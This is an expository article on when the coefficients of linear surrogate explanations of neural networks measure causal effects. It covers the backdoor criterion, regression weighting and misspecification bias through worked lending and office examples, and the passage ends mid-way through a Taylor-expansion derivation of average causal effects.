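# Regression-Based Explanations of Neural Networks: When Linear Coefficients Measure Causal Effects

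## Regression coefficients, causal effects and the backdoor criterion

A regression-based explanation of a neural network is a simple linear formula that approximates the network's output, with coefficients that people read as the influence of each input. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. These numbers seldom make sense individually, so explainers use a simpler formula that people can read. If a bank scores loan applicants with a network, an analyst might find that 0.2 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt comes close to the score, and tell an applicant that her debt counted against her. LIME, a popular explanation tool, fits its formula to the network's outputs on inputs that the explainer has altered.

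The applicant will probably take the −0.3 weight to mean that she would have scored higher with less debt, which is a causal claim. Whether the weight supports that claim is disputed. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) objects that such weights reflect correlation, not causation. Judging this objection requires some statistics and causal inference theory.

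### Fitting a line to a network

For the purpose of explaining it, a network is a function f that takes inputs x₁, …, xₖ and returns a number y = f(x₁, …, xₖ), such as a price or a probability. To build a linear surrogate, the explainer collects n sets of inputs, notes the network's output for each, and looks for the numbers b₀, b₁, …, bₖ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − b₀ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₖxᵢₖ )²

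This is the method of least squares. Squaring the gaps between the network's output and the line keeps gaps above and below the line from cancelling out, and gives one large gap more weight than several small ones with the same total.

With a single input, the slope works out as the covariance of x and y (how far they move together) divided by the variance of x (how far x spreads out). With two inputs, the coefficient of x₁ is

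b₁ = [ var(x₂)·cov(x₁, y) − cov(x₁, x₂)·cov(x₂, y) ] / [ var(x₁)·var(x₂) − cov(x₁, x₂)² ]

and it gives the slope of y on x₁ with x₂ held constant. Only variances and covariances enter the formula. Two things follow. The coefficient depends on which rows the explainer collected and on which other variables are in the model. And nothing in the calculation registers which variable causes which.

An example from *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), involving throws of two dice and their total, illustrates the second point. The least-squares line for the total, given the first die, has a slope of 1. The line for the first die, given the total, has a slope of 0.5. Both are correct as predictions. The slope of 1 is also a causal effect, because turning the first die to show one more pip raises the total by one. The slope of 0.5 is not, because writing a higher total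 on the score sheet doesn't change the die. The person fitting the lines has to know how dice work already to tell which slope is causal. Economists often call a regression coefficient "the effect of X", a usage that a footnote in the textbook chapter *Graphical Causal Models* describes as "horribly misleading".

### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model describes how things work using variables whose causes it leaves unexplained, variables it explains, and a function that computes each explained variable from its direct causes. Pearl and colleagues give a small example for pay: salary = 2 × years of schooling + 3 × years in the profession. This is a stronger claim than a regression equation of the same form, because it means that an employer determines the salary this way and would do so for any values of schooling and experience. The model's graph has an arrow from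 each direct cause to its effect.

An intervention, written do(x = a), replaces the function that normally determines x in the model with the constant a and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into x. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so days with low sales have less crime on average. Shutting every ice cream shop removes the arrow from temperature to sales but does not change crime.

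So there are two averages to keep apart. E[y | x] is the average of y among the cases where x happens to have a certain value. E[y | do(x)] is the average of y if somebody gave x that value in every case. Pearl and colleagues show how far apart they can be with an illustrative set of 700 patients, each of whom chose whether to take a new drug:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
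| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

The drug is associated with better recovery among men and among women, but with worse recovery overall. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. It arises in this example because estrogen slows recovery whether or not a woman takes the drug, and women chose the drug far more often than men did. Gender is a confounder, a common cause of taking the drug and of failing to recover. The bottom row compares drug takers, three-quarters of whom are women, with a group that is three-quarters men.

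To find the effect of the drug one has to work out what would happen if everybody took it. *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of the same book, derives the answer from two things that the intervention leaves alone. Handing everyone the drug does not change how many patients are men, so P(z), the share of the population at each level z of the control variable, stays the same. Nor does it change how a man or a woman responds to the drug, so E[y | x, z] stays the same too. And once everyone takes the drug, the takers have the same mix of men and women as the population. Together these give the adjustment formula:

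E[y | do(x)] = Σ_z E[y | x, z] · P(z)

The plain conditional average has almost the same form:

E[y | x] = Σ_z E[y | x, z] · P(z | x)

Only the weights change. P(z | x) is the share of each gender among the people who had that value of x, and P(z) is its share among everyone. Men made up 25% of the takers and 51% of the population. Weighting the takers' recovery rates, 93% for men and 73% for women, by the takers' own mix gives the 78% in the table, and weighting them by the population's mix gives about 83%. The same change lowers the rate for those who went without the drug from 83% to about 78%, so the drug raises the recovery rate by about five points. Backdoor adjustment compares outputs within each level of the control variables, then averages the differences according to how common each level is in the population.

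Regression gives a similar result when the model includes the control variable. A least-squares fit of recovery on the drug alone gives a coefficient of about −0.05. Adding gender as a second variable changes it to about +0.05, in line with the adjusted effect. The two methods can give different results because the adjustment formula weights each gender by its share of the population, while regression also takes account of how evenly that gender splits between takers and non-takers. In this table the weight on men is 52% by regression and 51% by adjustment, so the results are nearly the same. They could have differed noticeably if one gender had split very unevenly and the drug had worked very differently for men and women.

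### Which variables to control for

Controlling for more variables can move a coefficient further from the causal effect. Pearl and colleagues show this by taking the same counts, swapping the column headings, and replacing gender with blood pressure at the end of the study. In the new table, 83% of patients who take the drug recover, compared with 78% of those who don't, but the drug takers do worse both among patients with low blood pressure and among those with high blood pressure. This drug works by lowering blood pressure and is also slightly toxic. Blood pressure is therefore a mediator, a variable through which the drug affects recovery, and comparing patients with equal blood pressure removes the drug's benefit but not its toxic effect. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug should use the bottom row, which covers all patients. Because the counts are the same in both examples,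 no statistical test on the table could determine which row to use.

A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and controlling for it creates a spurious association between them. For example, the total of two dice is a collider. The dice are independent, but among throws that total seven, a 2 on the first die guarantees a 5 on the second.

The backdoor criterion turns these cases into one test. As Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defines it, a set of variables Z satisfies the criterion for the effect of x on y if two conditions hold:

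- Z contains no descendant of x, that is, nothing that x affects, directly or through other variables.
- Z blocks every path between x and y that has an arrow pointing into x.

A path here is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Controlling for a confounder or a mediator on a path blocks that path. A collider blocks its path unless we control for it or for one of its effects. Paths with an arrow into x are called "back doors", and through them x and y can be associated even if x has no effect on y. If Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, the adjustment formula with Z gives the causal effect.

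The backdoor criterion can be met without measuring every confounder. In another example from *The Effects of Interventions*, people's social and economic status influences both whether they get a drug and their weight, and weight affects recovery. The study did not record status, but controlling for weight is enough because it blocks the only backdoor path, which runs from the drug to status to weight to recovery. All of this holds only if the graph is right.

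Backdoor adjustment also requires overlap, which means that each value of x must occur at every level of the control variables. If no woman had taken the drug, the table would have an empty cell in place of the 73%, and the adjustment formula could not be computed. Pearl includes this requirement in his definitions by assuming that every combination has positive probability. A regression would still produce an estimate by applying the slope among men to women, but the program's output would not indicate that this is a guess.

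In a linear system, if a set Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for x and y, the coefficient on x in a regression of y on x and Z equals the total causal effect of x on y. The coefficients on the other variables don't necessarily equal their total effects. Reading them as if they did is common enough in medical papers to have a name, the Table 2 fallacy, after the table where the coefficients usually appear. In the drug regression, the drug's coefficient is its total effect on recovery. Gender affects recovery partly through drug-taking, which the regression holds fixed, so gender's coefficient is only its direct effect. A linear surrogate has a coefficient for every input, and people tend to interpret them all the same way.

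### Three questions about one input

With a network there is an additional complication, because two quantities can respond to a change: the network's output, and the real outcome that the network predicts. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, have an example small enough to compute. Parental income P affects the funding F of a child's school, and both affect the salary S that the school's graduates earn. On average,

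F = 2P³ and S = F − P².

Suppose a network has learned the second formula exactly, so it predicts F − P² from P and F. We want to know what happens when P increases from 0.5 to 1.

If we raise parental income (P) only in the network's input and hold school funding (F) fixed, the prediction falls by 1² − 0.5² = 0.75.

*The input with its consequences.* In the world, raising family income P from 0.5 to 1 also raises average school funding from 0.25 to 2. When the network receives both changes, its prediction rises by 1.75 − 0.75 = 1. The effect now has the opposite sign, even though the network and the change in P are the same.

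The effect on actual salaries is the same as the effect on this network's predictions, because the network has learned the true formula. Trained models often don't. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on data from these equations. With funding held fixed, its predicted salary rose with parental income, whereas the true salary falls. Income and funding rise together in the data, so a model can predict well even when it uses one in place of the other.

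Each of these questions is worth asking. A programmer checking whether a lending network reacts to postcode needs only the effect of changing that input. Someone asking how a network's scores would shift after a rise in the minimum wage also needs to include the consequences of that rise, and a school board deciding on a budget needs to know the effect on the real outcome. A coefficient may be the right answer to one of these questions and badly wrong for another, so people can dispute whether it is "causal" only because they have different questions in mind.

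The questions also need different information. The network f is enough to find the effect of changing the input alone. To include the consequences of that change for the other inputs, the explainer also needs a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, which must come from knowledge of the subject or further data. A partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output varies with one input, can sometimes estimate the effect on the real outcome. To draw it, the explainer sets the x column to a in every row of a data set, leaves the other columns unchanged, averages the model's outputs over all the rows, and repeats this for other values of a. The average is Σ_z f(a, z)·P(z), which is the adjustment formula with the network's prediction f(a, z) in place of E[y | a, z]. So if the network predicts the outcome accurately and the other inputs satisfy the backdoor criterion,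 the plot estimates the effect on the real outcome, a result that *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) credits to Zhao and Hastie. In the school example, the other inputs do not satisfy the criterion because funding is a consequence of parental income, and the plot shows a fall in salary where the total effect is a rise.

### Why networks are unusual subjects

Causal inference developed largely to study things that researchers cannot easily control. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and researchers never observe how the same patient would have fared otherwise. Backdoor adjustment is a substitute for an experiment when none has been run. Researchers who can randomise who gets the drug do not need it, because no arrow points into the treatment x, so the unadjusted difference in average outcomes between the groups estimates the effect.

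Anyone who can run a neural network can do better than randomisation by entering an applicant's data with a debt of 10,000, entering the same data with a debt of 5,000, and subtracting one output from the other. A confounder biases a comparison by influencing x, but here the explainer chooses x. Income and debt may be strongly correlated among real applicants, but this does not affect the comparison because income is the same in both runs. If the explainer changes many inputs at once and then fits a regression, the changes must be independent of one another, or the regression must include the other inputs.

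The causal structure of a network is also simpler than that of the world. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the network itself as a structural causal model in which the inputs affect the output but not one another, though they may share hidden causes. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, describe the indirect effects that this model omits. In the world, a person's socioeconomic status affects their education and their job, education affects the job, and all three affect income. In an ordinary network that predicts income from the other three, changing the status input changes neither of the other inputs. The inputs therefore have only direct effects on the output, unless someone adds indirect ones.

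Overlap also matters less, at least for questions about the input alone. The function f returns a number for any combination of inputs, including a ten-year-old with twenty years of work experience. That number is a fact about the network, but it may be of little use to someone who wants to know how the network behaves on the inputs it receives in practice.

Adjusting observed data becomes useful again when the explainer cannot run the network. Vendors often keep scoring models private, so an outsider may have only a file of past cases and their scores. People's circumstances determined the inputs in that file, so the inputs are correlated, and the outsider is in the same position as the drug researcher with the table of 700 patients.

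Running the network is also not enough to measure a variable's causal effect when that variable is not one of the network's inputs. A network that processes restaurant reviews takes words as input, so it has no input for "the reviewer liked the food". Changing that property requires rewriting the review, which may also change the review's length and tone. Running the network cannot measure effects on the real outcome either. Typing a higher income into a loan application changes the score but not the applicant's bank balance or her chances of repaying.

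## The objection of 2019, tested on networks with two inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the full objection in an appendix to their 2019 paper. They argue that regressing a network's output on its inputs estimates E[y | x₁, …, xₖ], whereas the causal effect of a single input depends on E[y | do(xᵢ)]. The two agree only if the analyst controls for all the backdoor variables and then averages over them. A linear surrogate's weights don't come from such an average, so causal statements based on them "would be far from the true picture".

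For someone studying patients this is mostly sound advice. But networks have two properties that patients lack, and both matter to the argument.

First, a network is deterministic, so its full set of inputs determines its output. The average output among cases with inputs x₁, …, xₖ is therefore just f(x₁, …, xₖ), whether somebody set those inputs or they arose on their own. This means that E[y | x₁, …, xₖ] and E[y | do(x₁, …, xₖ)] are the same function, and a regression flexible enough to fit it perfectly would reproduce the network.

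Second, if the inputs do not affect one another, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume, the other inputs satisfy the backdoor criterion for the input being studied. A hidden cause, such as having rich parents, may raise both an applicant's income and her savings. But it can affect the score only through the inputs, so every backdoor path from income to the score passes through another input, and holding that input fixed blocks the path.

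A regression on all the inputs already includes the right control variables. It can still go wrong by averaging the effects with the wrong weights or by fitting a shape that the network does not have. Three networks small enough to solve by hand show when each error happens.

### A linear network with correlated inputs

Suppose a lender's network computes the score

f = 2x₁ + 3x₂

where x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ is her savings, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. People with high incomes tend to have savings, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Adding one unit to the income input raises the score by 2 whatever the savings are, so the effect of income on the output is 2.

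The formula for a regression on two inputs needs the covariance of each input with the output:

cov(x₁, y) = 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4

cov(x₂, y) = 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 1 = 4.6

The coefficients are then

b₁ = (4.4 − 0.8 × 4.6) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.72 / 0.36 = 2

b₂ = (4.6 − 0.8 × 4.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 1.08 / 0.36 = 3

These are the network's own weights. The regression recovers both effects exactly, even though the inputs are strongly correlated and nobody randomised them. This is because least squares gives the linear formula with the smallest error, and here one linear formula has no error. Any other group of applicants would also give 2 and 3, unless their income and savings were perfectly correlated. The weighted average used in the 2019 argument would not change the result, since the effect of income is 2 at every level of savings.

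Now suppose the analyst has a file of incomes and scores with no column for savings. The slope of the score on income alone is 4.4 / 1 = 4.4, more than twice the effect. The general formula takes two lines. If y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, then

cov(x₁, y) = β₁ · var(x₁) + β₂ · cov(x₁, x₂)

and dividing by var(x₁) gives

slope of y on x₁ alone = β₁ + β₂ · cov(x₁, x₂) / var(x₁)

The second term, the omitted-variable bias, is the effect of the missing input multiplied by the slope from regressing that input on x₁, here 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The bias disappears if the missing input has no effect or is uncorrelated with x₁. It can also be large enough to reverse a sign. With a correlation of −0.8, the slope on income would be 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the analyst would conclude that the lender penalises high earners. The regression can fit well despite the bias. With the original correlation of 0.8, income alone accounts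 for 86% of the variance in the scores.

The 2019 objection describes this case best. E[y | x₁] is 4.4x₁, E[y | do(x₁)] is 2x₁, and the difference comes entirely from a variable the analyst did not control for.

Yet 4.4 can be the right answer if the question is about the total effect of income. Suppose each extra unit of income leads people to save 0.8 units more, and nothing else links income and savings. Then a one-unit rise in income changes the score by 2 directly and by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 through savings, for a total of 4.4. Savings is now a mediator, and the regression that leaves it out gives the total effect. As with the two drug tables, the numbers are the same in both cases.

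Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and in particular those that use their output at one step as an input at the next. These networks create their own mediators, because changing an early input changes later ones. A regression that includes the later inputs holds them fixed and so leaves out part of the early input's effect.

### A network with an interaction

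A second lender's network outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has both a steady job (x₁ = 1) and a clean repayment record (x₂ = 1), and 0 otherwise. This function is logical AND. Half of the applicants have clean records. Of these, 90% have steady jobs, compared with 50% of the other applicants. The table shows all four kinds of applicant and the output of the linear surrogate fitted to them by least squares.

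| Steady job | Clean record | Share of applicants | Network's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 1 | 0.93 |
| No | Yes | 5% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Yes | No | 25% | 0 | 0.13 |
| No | No | 25% | 0 | −0.13 |

Changing the job input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 for an applicant with a clean record and leaves it unchanged for an applicant without one. Half of the applicants have clean records, so the average causal effect of the job input is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

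The raw difference in approval rates is somewhat higher than this number. The approval rate is 45/70, or 0.643, among applicants with steady jobs and zero among the rest, so the difference is 0.643. The surrogate controls for the repayment record, which is the right variable to control for, but its coefficient for the job is 0.265, which is much too low.

To see where 0.265 comes from, it helps to write the coefficient another way. Predict x₁ from the other inputs with a straight line, and let r be the part of x₁ that the line fails to predict. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives

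b₁ = E[y · r] / E[r²]

so the regression relates the output only to this leftover part of x₁. Now take one group of applicants with the same repayment record, and let p be the share of them with steady jobs. With a single yes-or-no control variable, the straight-line prediction for each member of the group is exactly p. Those with jobs have r = 1 − p and those without have r = −p. If the average output is y₁ for the first and y₀ for the second, then within the group

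E[y · r] = p(1 − p) · y₁ − (1 − p)p · y₀ = p(1 − p) · (y₁ − y₀)

and E[r²] = p(1 − p). The difference y₁ − y₀ is the group's effect, and p(1 − p) is the variance of x₁ within the group. Adding up the groups, each multiplied by its share P(z) of all applicants, gives

b₁ = Σ P(z) · p(1 − p) · effect / Σ P(z) · p(1 − p)

Backdoor adjustment would weight each group by P(z) alone. The regression's extra factor, p(1 − p), is the variance within the group, which is largest when the group splits evenly. Here the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among applicants with clean records and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 among the others. The two groups are equally large, so applicants with clean records get 0.09 / 0.34, or 26.5%, of the weight. The effect is 1 in that group and 0 in the other, so the coefficient is 0.265.

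The usual reference for this result is Angrist (1998), *Estimating the Labor Market Impact of Voluntary Military Service*, which compared the earnings of American veterans with those of applicants who did not enlist. Angrist contrasts regression with matching, which compares veterans and non-veterans with the same characteristics and weights each comparison by the number of veterans. In his numerical example with two groups, matching puts 64% of the weight on the first group, while regression puts 26% on it. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) states the rule for inputs with any number of values, using the slope within each group instead of a difference.

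The raw difference of 0.643 is also an average of the two effects. Applicants without steady jobs get an output of 0 whatever their record, so differences in baseline outputs don't distort the comparison. The raw difference is therefore the average effect among applicants with steady jobs, 64.3% of whom have clean records. Changing the job entry to "no" for everyone in this group would lower their approval rate by 0.643. All three numbers are averages of the same two effects, 1 and 0, for different mixes of people. A lender might want the average for all applicants or for those with jobs, but it is hard to see why anyone would want it for a mix in which 26.5% have clean records.

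Aronow and Samii (2016), in *Does Regression Produce Representative Estimates of Causal Effects?*, call this mix the "effective sample". They worry that researchers work hard to collect data that represent a population, then run a regression that in effect reweights the data. In a summary for the journal's website, *Effect estimates are almost always "local." So what?* (2015), they add that the expected weight of each case equals the variance of the treatment given the control variables. An analyst can therefore estimate the weights by regressing the studied input on the others and squaring the residuals, and use them to check which cases the coefficient describes.

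Weighting by variance makes statistical sense for noisy data, because a group that splits evenly carries the most information about an effect. If the effect is the same in every group, the choice of weights cannot bias the result, and *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) notes that regression then gives the most precise estimate, as long as the noise is equally large everywhere. This reason does not apply to networks. Their outputs have no noise, so two runs per group, one with a job and one without, give each effect exactly. The same paper also describes a problem with inputs that have three or more categories, such as region. If effects vary, the coefficient on one category can include the effects of the others.

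### The same network with other applicants

Changing how many clean-record applicants have steady jobs changes the coefficient, although the network and the average causal effect stay the same. In each row of this table, half of the applicants have clean records, and half of those without clean records have steady jobs.

| Share of clean-record applicants with steady jobs | Coefficient of the job | Average causal effect | Variance explained by the surrogate |
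|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.265 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |

In the top row, overlap fails. No applicant has a clean record and no job, so the network's output equals x₂ for everyone in the file. The surrogate f = x₂ fits perfectly and gives the job a coefficient of zero. Someone with only the file could not distinguish this network from one that ignores jobs. Angrist points out that matching gives no weight to such a group either, and *Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?* (2024) describes regression as discarding it. Anyone who can run the network can find out whether it ignores jobs by entering one invented applicant with a clean record and no job.

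In the bottom row, having a job is unrelated to having a clean record, as it would be if an explainer set the job input by tossing a coin. The variance of x₁ is the same in both groups, so regression and adjustment use the same weights, and the coefficient equals the average causal effect. The surrogate is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which misses the network's output by 0.25 for every kind of applicant. This is the worst fit of any row, while the most misleading coefficient is in the row where the surrogate fits perfectly.

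People who use surrogates often report how closely the surrogate matches the network, but this table is a reason not to take a close match as evidence about effects. A close match doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of the real outcome either. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicted medical insurance costs and reported a match of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet the surrogate did worse at predicting the actual costs.

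A linear network would have given the same coefficients in every row where the inputs were not perfectly correlated. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove more generally that, among data sets with the same average response to the inputs, least-squares coefficients depend on the input distribution if and only if that response is nonlinear. Two analysts who explain the same network using customers from different cities may therefore publish different coefficients without either making a mistake. Buja and colleagues treat a regression coefficient as a summary of the function and the input distribution together, which seems the right way to think about a surrogate.

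The 2019 objection also applies to standard errors. When the response is nonlinear, two random samples from the same population give different fitted lines even if the response contains no noise, as is the case with a network. The usual standard errors treat the misfit as random noise of constant size, so they can be too small or too large. In data on homelessness in Los Angeles, resampling the rows gave a standard error for the coefficient on the share of vacant property about 1.5 times as large as the usual formula did.

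The weighting problem has a simple cure. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, argue that the odd weights are a symptom of misspecification: the regression assumes one effect for everybody when effects differ between groups. They recommend adding the product of the studied variable and each control, after subtracting the control's average. In the lending example the average of x₂ is 0.5, and

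x₁x₂ = 0.5x₁ + x₁(x₂ − 0.5)

so a regression that includes the column x₁(x₂ − 0.5) fits the network exactly and gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.5. Subtracting the average matters. With the plain product x₁x₂, the coefficient of x₁ would be 0, which is the effect for applicants whose records are not clean.

Hazlett and Shinkre tested regression with the product term on simulated data with seven equally common groups. The treatment's effect ran from −9 in the lowest group to 9 in the highest and averaged zero. In the three lowest groups 10% of people got the treatment, and in the other four 50% did. Over 500 simulated samples, ordinary regression gave an average effect of about 2.02, while regression with the product term gave 0.005.

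### A network with a curve

Variance weighting guarantees that the coefficient lies between the smallest and largest of the groups' effects, because the weights are never negative and add up to one. This guarantee depends on the straight line correctly predicting the share with jobs in each group. A line can always do this when the control has two values, but it may not be able to when there are three.

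Take a network that predicts how uncomfortable an office is. One input, x₂, is the temperature: −1 for too cold, 0 for right and 1 for too hot, each a third of the time. The other input, x₁, is an index of complaints from staff. Complaints rise when the office is too cold or too hot, so x₁ equals x₂² plus independent random noise with a variance of 2/9. The network has learned the function

f = x₂²

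and ignores the complaints, so the effect of x₁ on its output is exactly zero.

The output is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9. The other quantities follow:

- var(x₁) = 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9
- cov(x₁, y) = 2/9, since the noise is independent of the output
- cov(x₂, y) = 0 and cov(x₁, x₂) = 0, because hot and cold days cancel out

The regression on both inputs therefore gives

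b₁ = (2/9) / (4/9) = 0.5 and b₂ = 0

According to this surrogate, the network depends on complaints and ignores the temperature. The reverse is true.

Confounding explains the correlation between complaints and output, because the temperature affects both. The regression includes the temperature, which satisfies the backdoor criterion. Proper backdoor adjustment would give an effect of zero, because the output is constant at each of the three temperatures. The regression fails because it controls for the temperature only by subtracting a straight line. The best line for predicting complaints from temperature is flat, at a height of 2/3, so subtracting it removes only the average. The leftover part of x₁ still contains all of the variation in x₂², which is what the network computes.

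Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, separates the two ingredients of such a coefficient. Let u be the difference between x₁ and its true average given the controls, and let Δ be the difference between that true average and the straight line's prediction. Then

b₁ = [ cov(y, u) + cov(y, Δ) ] / [ var(u) + var(Δ) ]

The part with cov(y, u) is a weighted sum of real effects, and the part with cov(y, Δ) is what Kunievsky calls misspecification bias. In the office example, u is the random noise and Δ is x₂² − 2/3. Cov(y, u) is 0, cov(y, Δ) is 2/9, and u and Δ each have variance 2/9, so the coefficient is 0.5 and all of it is bias.

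Kunievsky's simulations show that the problem also occurs outside this example. In one, the studied variable has no effect on the outcome, but both are curved functions of the control variable, and the coefficient is −0.512. In another, the true effect is 1 and the coefficient is 1.997, but only 0.003 of that comes from the effect and the rest is bias. A large Δ increases the denominator of the formula, so it shrinks the contribution of the real effect as well as adding bias.

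The formula also shows when the bias disappears. If the average of the studied input is a linear function of the controls, Δ is zero, and the coefficient is a weighted average of real effects even if the network is highly nonlinear. If the network itself is linear, the coefficient is correct however the inputs are related, as with income and savings. If the network is linear only in the controls, the coefficient can still be biased, because a curved effect of x₁ can be correlated with Δ. The surrogate's fit to the output does not show how the studied input depends on the controls. Kunievsky advises worrying more about this dependence than about how the controls affect the outcome.

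Several changes would repair the office surrogate. Adding x₂² as a third column gives that column a coefficient of 1 and complaints a coefficient of 0. Adding a yes-or-no column for each temperature except a baseline also gives complaints a coefficient of 0, and the analyst doesn't have to guess the shape of the curve. Kunievsky suggests adding an estimate of the studied variable's average given the controls, which in this example is x₂² again. Someone who can run the network can instead set the complaints at random. Their average is then the same at every temperature, so a straight line fits it exactly, and the coefficient of complaints becomes zero without extra columns.

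Randomising the complaints still leaves the temperature's coefficient at zero, and confounding is not the cause. Moving from cold to right lowers the output by 1 and moving from right to hot raises it by 1, so the average change is zero. Buja and colleagues use the same function to show how much a slope depends on the range of the input. A regression of x² on x gives a slope of 0 if x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, a slope of 2 for the values 0, 1 and 2, and a slope of 4 for 1, 2 and 3. Each slope is a correct average over its own range, but anyone who took the slope of 0 to mean that the network ignores the input would be badly misled.

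### How far the objection holds

The 2019 argument is correct that a coefficient need not equal E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)], and that the averaging step matters as well as the controls. People who say that a regression "controls for" the repayment record rarely add that it also changes the weight of each group, and this reweighting alone accounts for the gap between 0.265 and 0.5. The argument also holds for any analyst whose file lacks some of the network's inputs.

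The 2019 objection is worded too broadly in three places. According to it, a regression gives the causal effect only if it controls for all the backdoor variables and averages over them. But controlling for a set of variables that blocks every backdoor path is enough, even if the set leaves out some confounders. Averaging is unnecessary when the network is linear, and if the input is randomised, the regression doesn't need controls.

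The 2019 objection also presents regressing on all the input variables as the error. For a network whose inputs do not affect one another, including them all closes the backdoor paths, and leaving one out raised the coefficient from 2 to 4.4. The regressions for the lender's AND function and the office network go wrong for other reasons: they average unequal effects with unsuitable weights or fit a line to a curve. Calling both problems "correlation rather than causation" points people to the wrong remedy. They might draw causal diagrams of the loan market when they only need to add a column to the regression or run the network a few more times.

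The main text of the paper raises the same objection to methods that fit a regression to inputs the explainer has altered. But in those methods the explainer decides how the inputs vary and can remove the correlations between them. The paper's own method also fits a regression. It sets one input to a series of values, computes the average output at each, and fits a polynomial to those averages. So whether a method uses regression cannot determine whether its explanations are causal.

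*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simple surrogate meant to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a network. It measures misspecification by the error that remains even for the best surrogate of the permitted kind. This framing is more useful because it separates two complaints that the 2019 objection combines. No linear formula can reproduce the AND function, so there are questions about it that no linear surrogate can answer. But a linear surrogate can answer a question about the average effect of the job input, as the coefficient of 0.5 from randomised inputs shows.

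### Conditions for reading a coefficient as an effect

For the coefficient of one input to equal that input's average causal effect on the network's output, it is enough that the following hold together:

- The other variables in the regression satisfy the backdoor criterion. All the remaining inputs will do if the inputs do not affect one another. An analyst with a file of past outputs has to ask whether it contains every input that the network uses.
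- The regression has a suitable form. Either it matches the network's function, or the average of the studied input is linear in the controls. The second can be checked without looking at the output at all, by plotting the average of the studied input against each control.
- The effect is the same for everyone, or the regression's weights suit the question. If effects vary, product terms with centred controls can restore the population's weights, provided that the function has the form those terms assume.
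- The data have overlap. With many inputs almost every row is unique, so an analyst cannot verify this by counting.
- The controls include no mediators, if the question is about the total effect of a change that spreads to other inputs.

Anyone who can run the network can ensure the first four by setting the studied input at random, independently of the other inputs, and choosing its values to suit the question. The last still requires a causal model of the inputs.

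## Average causal effects computed by setting one input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose to do without a linear surrogate and calculate the effect of each input directly. As for a partial dependence plot, the explainer sets input xᵢ to a value α in every row of a data set and averages the network's outputs. That average is E[y | do(xᵢ = α)]. Subtracting a baseline gives the causal attribution of that value:

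ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

For a yes-or-no input, the usual baseline is the average output with the input set to 0. For a continuous input, it is the mean of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all values of α between the input's lowest and highest, weighted equally. An input that never changes the output has the same average output at every value, so its attribution is always zero.

Average causal effects describe the office network more accurately than the surrogate did. The network computes the square of the temperature x₂ and does not use the complaints x₁, yet the surrogate's coefficients were 0.5 for complaints and 0 for temperature. Setting the complaints to any value leaves the average output at 2/3, so their attribution is zero. Setting the temperature to α gives an output of α², whose mean between −1 and 1 is 1/3. Subtracting this mean gives the temperature an attribution of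 2/3 when the office is too cold or too hot and −1/3 when the temperature is right.

The sign of an attribution depends on both the network and the range chosen for the input. If the temperature ranged from −2 to 2, the baseline would be 4/3, and the attribution of a temperature of 1 would change from 2/3 to −1/3. A negative value means only that the output is below its average over the chosen range.

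### Why this is backdoor adjustment

If the inputs do not affect one another, setting one leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, even when a hidden cause makes them correlated. Once an input is set, its only remaining paths to the other inputs run through the output, which is a collider and so blocks them. The average over the rows is therefore the one given by the adjustment formula with all the other inputs as controls. Chattopadhyay and colleagues extend the partial dependence plot with this causal justification and a faster way to calculate the average.

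### The algorithm

Averaging over n rows takes n runs of the network for each value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also worry that the average would be noisy when there are many inputs, but its standard error depends on the number of rows and the spread of the outputs, not directly on the number of inputs.

Their shortcut replaces the network with a quadratic function that matches it near the average row. Let μ be the list of average inputs, with α in place of the average of xᵢ. The second-order Taylor expansion around μ is

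f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ)

Here ∇f(μ) lists the slopes of the output in each input, and the Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which record how each slope changes as each input changes. Averaging over the rows removes the middle term, because x − μ averages to zero. This leaves

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ · Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

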